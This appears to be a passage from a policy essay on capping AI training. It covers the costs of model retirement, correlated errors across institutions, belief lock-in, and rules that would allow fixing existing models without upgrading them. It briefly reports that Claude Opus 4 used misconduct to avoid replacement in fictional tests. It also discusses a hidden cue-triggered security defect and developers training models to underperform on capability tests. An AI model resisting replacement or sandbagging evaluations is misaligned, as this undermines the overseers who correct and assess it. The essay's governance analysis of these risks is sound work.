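The insurer's staff adapt too. A claims handler who has worked with one model for three years knows which reports it tends to misread and checks those by hand. Much of that knowledge becomes useless when the model changes. Old records also become harder to compare with new ones. If the model rates each claim for suspected fraud, the company can safely compare a 2026 rating with a 2029 rating only if the same model gave both. Anthropic lists, among the downsides of retiring models, that they are no longer available for comparative studies.

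Frequent model retirements limit this dependence. A company that expects to switch models within a year or two has a reason to keep its software adaptable. If a cap kept one model in service for a decade, that reason would mostly disappear, and switching would get harder every year.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

People also become attached to particular models. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*).

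OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

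Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. The users described relationships built through long use and doubted that newer models could adequately replace GPT-4o. A hashtag like this mostly attracts people who are upset, so the posts are better evidence of what the attachment was like than of how common it was. For some users, a companion they had named existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Others tried to build their own versions before the model was withdrawn (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

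Software developers also lost access to a version of GPT-4o on February 17, when OpenAI withdrew the one that was updated along with ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so companies that had built software around the later behaviour had no exact substitute.

Users' attachment to a model can also make its defects harder to fix. OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. So some users who fought to keep GPT-4o may have been defending a trait that the company wanted to correct. Under a ten-year cap, people could use one model for eight times as long as GPT-4o was the default. A developer that then changed the model's manner might face a much bigger protest, and would have no stronger model to offer in return.

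To make retirement less final, Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their development and use when it retires them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, remains available to paying subscribers. Anthropic doesn't promise continued access to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

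A company's promise to preserve a model's weights is a weak guarantee if it lasts only as long as the company, because a training cap might last decades. If the owner of a closed model went bankrupt and the weights were lost, a low cap would prevent anyone from training an equally capable model. Governments might therefore want someone else to hold a copy of the weights.

### One error in many institutions

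Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same creditworthy applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%, because an applicant rejected by one bank will be rejected by the others too.

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is the most accurate one available, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two hires are better on average if both firms use their own. This is because two independent rankings contain more information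 about the candidates than one ranking used twice. So every firm may have a good reason to choose the leading model, even though the overall result is worse.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and co-authors examined whether systems that share training data or models tend to reject the same people. Their results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants through online games. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a poor performance could follow them from one employer to the next.

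Of the people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 0.02% would have been rejected from all ten. This estimate is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but a more careful comparison by Bommasani and colleagues also found significantly more applicants rejected from every position than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers, which probably used a mixture of screening methods.

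The pymetrics algorithms were not language models. For language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that buying from a different developer than one's competitors reduces the problem less than one would expect. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job.

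| Measure | If choices were random | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 33% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 13% | 42% |
| Applicants with no interview from any of 20 employers | 0.3% | about 20% |

Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not every blanket rejection was a mistake. The more worrying result is that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Errors would therefore be correlated without a cap too, and the correlation might grow as models improve. But new models would probably make somewhat different errors from old ones, so a person whom today's models misjudge would have another chance after the next release, which a long cap could take away.

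Post-training seems to cause part of the agreement between models. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between job applicants, before and after post-training. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase came from better judgement, since the post-trained models paid more attention to skills and qualifications. But they were also 3.6% less likely to favour older applicants than the base models, with eight of the ten shifting in that direction. Across groups defined by race, sex and age, the share whom every model rejected ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Developers could therefore try to reduce this shared bias by changing post-training, without a new base model.

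Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right or wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

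Those numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. In their tests, 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but neither team compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues still found that 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 newer models included a river. They could make answers more varied by changing the prompt, but most people will probably never ask for variety and will therefore get similar answers.

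### How models and people reinforce each other's beliefs

If millions of people consult the same model, their opinions may become more alike. Developers then train the next model on what those people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a whole population confident in a false belief.

Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each of them keeps making noisy observations of it. The AI combines its own estimate with the people's, giving each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's own. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. Each trip around the loop, from people to AI and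 back, multiplies the confidence in those recycled opinions by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is above 1, this confidence grows exponentially, while new observations arrive at a constant rate. Random errors in the earliest observations then outweigh everything people learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the truth. At 1 or below, the group always settles on the truth eventually. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. For a chatbot with millions of users, even tiny weights would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

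They also ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held views on topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising what the agents believed. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. This illustrates how the loop could work, but it isn't strong evidence about people, because the agents had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the topics.

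The usage data are more relevant but less clear. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages on moral, political and religious subjects were in a year of WildChat conversations. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the service switched to a newer GPT version. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred, and a new version might, for example, attract different uses.

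### What freezing the weights does to the loop

If nobody retrains a model, it stops learning from its users. λ₁ then falls to zero, and so does the product in the formula, however much people trust the model. On this theory, a strict cap would prevent the runaway growth in confidence, while without a cap each release would renew the loop.

However, the model would still influence people. Suppose that someone gives its opinion as much weight as m observations of their own, and has made n observations. The model then accounts for this share of their belief:

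m / (m + n)

If a person gives the model's opinion the weight of 100 observations, it accounts for half of their belief after 100 observations of their own and a tenth after 900. An outdated opinion would slowly lose its influence, provided that the person counted it only once. If they treated every conversation with the model as new evidence, the opinion's weight would grow along with their own observations, and its influence might never fade. Observation also does less to correct a model's leanings on moral questions, because no number of observations will settle whether a person should put a career before the care of a parent.

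Developers could restart the loop without training a new model by correcting an old one with recent ratings from its users, which would raise λ₁ above zero again. Web search has a similar effect, because a frozen model that reads today's web pages takes in text that its users wrote, often with its help. A developer can limit this by choosing training examples from people who haven't relied on the model, but such people would become harder to find each year under the cap.

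A freeze would replace a feedback loop that can amplify new errors with a steady pull towards the opinions of the year when training ended. That pull seems less dangerous for questions of fact, since evidence can eventually overcome a fixed influence. It is less clear that this holds for values, particularly if society's attitudes would otherwise have changed.

### Why a long cap need not be permanent

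Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a belief that has become irreversible. A training cap could last for decades without making any belief irreversible. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider what an institution would need to pursue one set of values for millions of years. It would have to store a detailed record of those values without losing information. It would also need AI systems, at least as capable as people, that could interpret the values faithfully in new situations and act on them, and enough power to defend itself against any outside threat.

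A cap on training would contribute only slightly to permanent lock-in of a set of values. People can preserve a model exactly, along with whatever values it has. But existing models have alignment defects that make them unreliable for protecting anyone's values, and governments could still amend or abandon the cap. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also aims to stop developers from building the kind of AI that permanent lock-in requires, which would probably arrive sooner without a cap.

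However, if developers had already built such systems when the cap took effect, the cap would exempt those systems and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Whoever controlled the exempt models could then come much closer to meeting all three conditions than they could in open competition.

Even without permanent lock-in, a cap could become politically hard to lift. The owners of the strongest existing models would profit from the lack of competition, and their customers would want to protect the software and habits they had built up over years. A later government could still overcome this resistance, though not easily, and many other old laws are hard to change for similar reasons.

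### The case for keeping models stable

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the best-known objection to shared algorithms, that the same people will be rejected everywhere, is mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. A candidate whom the first employer ranks second may well be the next employer's first choice, because the top candidate has already taken a job. Using many algorithms would change who misses out, but there is no general reason to expect that fewer people would.

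They add that an unchanging algorithm need not reject the same person every year, because a candidate who gains a qualification will score higher. If every employer uses the same algorithm, auditors also have only one to examine for discrimination. If employers use ninety, an unfair result might come from the way the algorithms interact, which would be hard to trace.

Some of the research on correlated errors supports the defenders. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each applicant could take only one job. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when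 employers chose at random. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare such a hiring market can lose, and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

This answer works well for hiring, where rejecting one person leaves the job for another, but less well where nothing is scarce. If every hospital relies on a model that overlooks the same rare disease, the patients it misses are harmed and nobody benefits. Some people also can't improve their score. An applicant can gain a qualification, but can't change their age if the model marks down people over 45. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms can be better informed than one. They suggest combining many algorithms into a single shared system, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Under a cap, that system would have to combine existing models that already share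 many errors.

Stability helps auditors more clearly. Bommasani and colleagues could test what would have happened if applicants had applied everywhere, because pymetrics could still run 495 of its old models. They found that every applicant in the sample would have passed at least 52 of them. But the sample had shrunk from 1,000 people to 939 because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years. Language models often disappear before anyone can study them this closely. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A six-month audit begun at launch would have ended after ChatGPT users had lost access to the model.

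Leaving a model unchanged also avoids new faults, such as the flattery that an update brought to GPT-4o. Replacing models less often would give them fewer occasions to resist retirement, which carries some risk. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to misconduct to avoid replacement when it had no other option.

Rapid turnover of frontier models may also concentrate use on a few companies, because only developers who can pay for one frontier model after another stay competitive. OpenAI automatically moves its business customers to its newest models, so a new defect can reach all of them at once. A limit on pretraining loss could ease this concentration by letting slower developers catch up with the leaders at the limit. A low FLOP cap would worsen concentration at the top of the market, since no newcomer could lawfully match the strongest existing models.

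The effects of a cap, compared with those of the present pace of releases, depend heavily on whether developers may repair existing models. Suppose a new model replaces the old one each year, and each has ten serious errors that affect many institutions, none of them shared with the model before it. Users face ten errors at any time, but different ones each year. Under a cap, a model that stays in service also starts with ten. If auditors find a fifth of the remaining errors each year and the developer fixes them without causing others, about one is left after ten years. If the cap forbids repairs, all ten remain and keep harming the same people.

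## Rules that would permit correction without permitting more capable models

A rule that lets developers repair existing models could also let them make those models more capable, because the same training can do both. For example, if a developer trains a medical assistant to check its reasoning before it answers, the assistant makes fewer mistakes that endanger patients, but it probably also gets better at other hard problems.

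### How limits on post-training leave less room for repair

Regulators could limit pretraining but not post-training, which would keep every repair to a finished base model legal. Larsen and colleagues doubt that such a limit would stay effective for long. If post-training alone produced a superhuman AI researcher, which they find plausible, that AI could most likely build even smarter systems without breaking a perplexity cap.

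OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's base models have improved a lot since GPT-5.3, so its latest gains didn't come from post-training alone. Larsen and colleagues also say it's unclear how much post-training can achieve without better base models.

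A loss limit could also create more defects to repair. If it pushed companies towards smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, reward hacking might become more common.

The obvious response is to limit post-training as well. Let R be the compute that the largest necessary repair takes, and U the compute of the smallest run that would make the model dangerously more capable. A limit L allows the repair and prevents the upgrade only if:

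R ≤ L < U

Nobody knows U for any current model. Suppose it is ten times R when the cap begins. If training efficiency triples each year, U falls to the original level of R after 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). R may fall too, which would preserve the gap, but regulators would still have to lower L repeatedly so that it stayed below U. A cautious regulator would set L well below the best estimate of U, and the most thorough repairs would be the first to become illegal.

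### One hidden defect under five rules

Suppose a cap has been in force for three years when auditors find a serious defect in a model that many banks and hospitals use. When the model writes code that handles passwords, it sometimes leaves out a security check, but only if the project contains a certain cue. The auditors suspect there are other cues they haven't found.

The model has 100 billion active parameters and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it on 20 million tokens of good examples takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP and fixes its behaviour for the known cue. To have a better chance of fixing its behaviour for unknown cues, the developer wants to go back to the base model and continue pretraining it on 300 billion tokens, many of them from documents about well-behaved AI systems. That takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Repeating the reinforcement learning on 20 billion tokens adds 2 × 10²², for a total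 of 2 × 10²³. Nobody has shown that this deeper repair works on a model of this size, but a developer might reasonably want to try it.

| Rule | Who decides | What they check | Does the deeper repair go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 10²³ FLOP per run | Inspectors | Chip use and declared compute | Only in separate runs |
| Exemption for approved safety work | A safety agency | Purpose, data and code | Yes, if the agency agrees |
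| Retraining up to equal measured capability | Licensed testers | Test scores before and after | Yes, if scores barely rise |
| Loss limit | An adjudicator, not yet named | The base model's loss on a shared text | Yes, unless loss falls below the limit |
| Cap on the share of compute for capability research | The company and an outside auditor | Logs of all computing | Yes, within the share |

A compute allowance is the easiest rule to verify, since inspectors only have to count operations, but the count would not distinguish a repair from an upgrade. In the example, the developer could split the continued pretraining into two runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP and do the reinforcement learning in a third. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would seem to allow this with approval. If governments closed that loophole, they would have to raise the limit to 2 × 10²³ FLOP to allow the repair. Xiaomi's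 reinforcement learning run, which made its model much better at long software tasks, would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP in a model with 100 billion active parameters. The higher limit would cover either this repair or nearly three upgrades of that size.

An exemption for approved safety work depends on the purpose of a run, so it can allow a large repair without allowing an equally large upgrade. But a developer can describe an upgrade as a repair. In the run by Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, only 5% of the training was meant to teach good behaviour. A developer could submit a similar run as safety work, and the agency would have to decide whether the other 95% was necessary.

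Governments could also abuse the exemption by refusing a rival country's repair. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that decisions to block models will inevitably involve contested judgement calls, given the current state of risk assessment. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies less.

Outsiders may be unable to check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An agency approving repairs would face the same problem with less time to decide. It could let the developer apply the small fix immediately, then rule on the deeper repair by a fixed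 deadline.

Under a rule of equal measured capability, the developer may retrain as much as necessary, provided that the repaired model scores no more than m points above the original:

score after repair ≤ original score + m

Kaplan already wants any pacing regime to include a capability score taken after post-training. For repairs, much depends on m, the margin by which a repaired model may outscore the original. If random error gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8. With m at zero, a repaired model exactly as capable as the original would fail half the time. With m at 4.7, 95% of such models would pass, but so would half of those with a real gain of 4.7 points.

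Testers would therefore have to compare every repaired model with the original. If they compared it with the latest version, five repairs that each added 4.5 points would raise the score by more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests and restore its abilities later. Testing is getting harder even when developers are honest. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Because testing comes after training, the more capable weights already exist when a model fails, so the rule would have to require the developer to delete them.

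A loss limit would allow the repair, unless the continued pretraining improved the base model's predictions enough to cross the limit. But it would also allow the upgrade, which is its main problem. Companies could also cheat on the measurement. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it assigns Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, which would make it look hopeless. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

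Differences in how companies' models split text into tokens can distort the measure even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If one model uses 30% more tokens for the same text, a score of 0.91 becomes 0.70 even though the model predicts the whole text no better. Regulators can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to game. Larsen and colleagues would support even the simple version of the limit, because companies could start with it and amend it later.

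A cap on the share of compute used for capability research would hardly affect this repair, even if auditors counted the whole repair as capability research. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, a company with 100,000 H100s could do it in about half an hour. With a 15% cap, the repair would use 0.04% of the year's allowance, or 0.4% if failed trials took ten times as much compute as the final run. But the company could use the rest of the allowance to build stronger models, so this rule could support a slowdown but not sustain a halt.

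Under a halt, the most workable rule is probably an exemption for approved repairs, combined with a capability test against the original model and a generous compute limit. The agency would judge the purpose of each run, the test would catch many upgrades disguised as repairs, and the compute limit would restrict the damage from those the test missed.

Regulators could also restrict what companies do with a repaired model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a "freeze", under which companies can't use models above a set capability level for AI research. Hospitals could still use a repaired model that crossed the level, but companies couldn't use it to help build its successor. The post also discusses a lag, which works like Amodei's waiting period. If every repair restarted the wait, companies would have a reason to put repairs off. The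 post's alternative wording avoids this by allowing any model no more capable than those the company had months earlier. On balance, elifland and romeo find compute caps about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two approaches.

### Where auditors would draw the line

A cap on capability research requires someone to sort all of a company's computing into categories. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each research job with its owner, chips, code and datasets. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and the company might publish the totals every two weeks. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capability research. They mainly want to prevent companies from making large capability gains with compute that falls outside the cap.

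In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They exempt "narrow safety activities", but suggest dropping the exemption if auditors find it hard to apply. Deep repairs are hard to classify, so they could lose the exemption just when developers needed it. Small repairs would be allowed either way, because Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses very little compute as negligible.

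Each published report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capability research, sampled in proportion to the compute they used. If an upgrade disguised as a repair took a share p of that compute, the chance of sampling it at least once would be:

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

At 10% of the compute, the chance of detection is 96%. At 1%, the chance is 26% for one report, but detection is almost certain over a year of reports. Sampling would usually miss a short run, such as the deeper repair in the example, which takes half an hour. It is therefore a good way to check long research programmes but not single training runs.

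Larsen and Dean concede that companies could get round the basic version of their scheme, for example by misclassifying work or moving it to chips outside the company. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, even against a determined company. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on accounts of compute use like these, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A limit on repairs would depend on them for the same reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor those figures.

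The European Union compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train it. The EU's AI Act places duties such as documentation on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 160 times the compute used for the deeper repair in the example. A hospital group could therefore make that repair to an open-weight model of that size without taking on a provider's duties.

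The guideline determines who is responsible for a modified model and doesn't forbid any training, so it can't serve as a cap as written. A limit of one third would also be far too high. DeepSeek's post-training of V3.2 took more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining, so a third of the original compute would be enough for up to three such efforts. But a percentage has an advantage over a fixed number because it allows more compute for repairing larger models. An allowance of 1% would permit 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, five times what the deeper repair requires.

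### How the naval powers separated refits from rearmament

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 faced a similar problem with battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, but the ships they kept would need protection against newer weapons. The treaty allowed each navy to rebuild a ship only to defend it against aircraft and submarines. Shipyards could add up to 3,000 tons per ship in deck armour or in bulges along the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. They could not change the side armour, or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of the main guns. An exception let France and Italy fit larger guns.

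This clause combined a permitted purpose, a limit on size and a list of forbidden changes. The size limit was about 9% of the largest ship the treaty allowed. A version for AI could permit training to fix a proven defect, using up to a set percentage of the compute used to train the original model, as long as the model did not improve at listed abilities such as AI research or hacking.

The treaty also let a navy replace a battleship 20 years after its completion and start building the new one after 17, though with a few exceptions nobody could start one until late 1931. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. A navy could immediately replace a ship lost by accident, within the same limits. Under a similar clause, an AI company that lost a model's weights or found a backdoor it couldn't remove could train a new model up to the old one's measured capability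 without waiting for the cap to end.

The comparison fails on measurement, because an inspector can measure a gun but no instrument measures a model's capability directly. A bulge also made a ship safer without making its guns more powerful, and tended to slow the ship down, whereas many repairs to a model make it better at its work. Even with ships, governments disagreed about which changes were refits and which were upgrades. In the 1920s the United States wanted to raise the elevation of the guns on its older battleships so that they could fire further. Britain objected that this was forbidden reconstruction, although the list of forbidden changes did not mention elevation.

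Ships also wear out, so every navy would eventually need new ones. Because model weights don't wear out, a replacement age for models would have to be based on outdated knowledge or accumulated defects. The treaty's effect on cruisers is a closer match to AI. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build, and the powers went on to compete in heavy cruisers. Kaplan fears that companies would similarly shift their efforts from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

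### Duties to repair and powers to withdraw

Even a well-written exemption would permit repairs without requiring them. Only the company that holds a closed model's weights can retrain it, and under a low cap its customers would have no stronger model to switch to. The company might therefore decide that a costly repair wasn't worth making. Car makers in the United States generally have to fix safety defects free of charge. A cap could come with a similar duty to contain a proven defect within days and, by a later deadline, either repair it or explain why the company couldn't.

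Lawsuits could put further pressure on companies. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. A company sued under a cap might argue that the law had forbidden it to repair the model, but a court could find that it should have filtered the model's output or withdrawn the model. Liability would then encourage companies to repair models where the law allowed it and otherwise to restrict or withdraw them. It works less well for harm that victims can't trace, such as a loan refused because of a model's hidden bias. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety on its own.

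If a company went bankrupt or refused to act, a government could appoint someone else to repair the model. That person would need the weights, the base model and probably the original training data. Storing copies with a trusted body would make this possible, but it would also give thieves another target. Embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as an employee under Amodei's plan, could find defects and check repairs without taking the weights away.

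Nobody can enforce a duty to repair every copy of an open-weight model. Governments could require the operators of monitored data centres to install the repaired version, but people with smaller, unmonitored clusters could keep running the old one.

Some defects will be so dangerous that the model can't stay in service while it is repaired. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, wants governments to be able to block commercial releases and internal training or use. A law on existing models would also need an explicit power to withdraw a model years after its release. Using that power would be harder under a low cap, because hospitals and banks might depend on the model and nobody could lawfully build its equal. Regulators would then be tempted to tolerate the defect. They could reduce that temptation by requiring critical users to keep a second supplier, withdrawing a model from its riskiest uses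 first, and giving any developer whose model they withdraw the right to train a replacement of equal capability.

### Reviewing and ending the limit

Regulators would get some of these rules wrong, so a long cap needs regular review. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. The powers met earlier than that, in London in 1930, and most of them agreed to put off building new battleships until the end of 1936. That meeting lengthened the wait for replacements, and a review of an AI cap could do the same. Eight years would be much too long between reviews for AI. Governments could review the repair rules every year, using records of how many repairs the agency had refused and how long its decisions took. They could change those rules without reopening the limit on new models.

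Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how such a cap might end. None of the arms and environmental treaties it surveys sets conditions that would end the treaty once met. The treaties mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. Japan, for example, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Five years is a long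 time to use a flawed model, but much less than the decades that Scher and colleagues consider possible.

Finke imagines raising the compute limit in steps. If training efficiency triples each year, each tenfold increase would allow an old model to be replaced about two years sooner. The people deciding on these steps would need to consider more than the models' capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants equal attention paid to how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Better monitoring would also help developers find hidden defects in existing models.

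Under one condition that Finke considers, countries could relax the cap after a period with few harmful incidents involving the existing models, which people would still be using. Companies that wanted to build stronger models would then have a reason to repair the ones they had. They would also have a reason to hide incidents, and Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately. He doubts that having few incidents with today's models would show that stronger ones were safe.

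A fixed end date also discourages deep repairs, because a company that expects to train a new model in a year has little reason to spend money on fixing the old one. If the countries then extended the agreement by two years, users would be left with the unrepaired model for three. The duty to repair should therefore apply until the old model leaves service.
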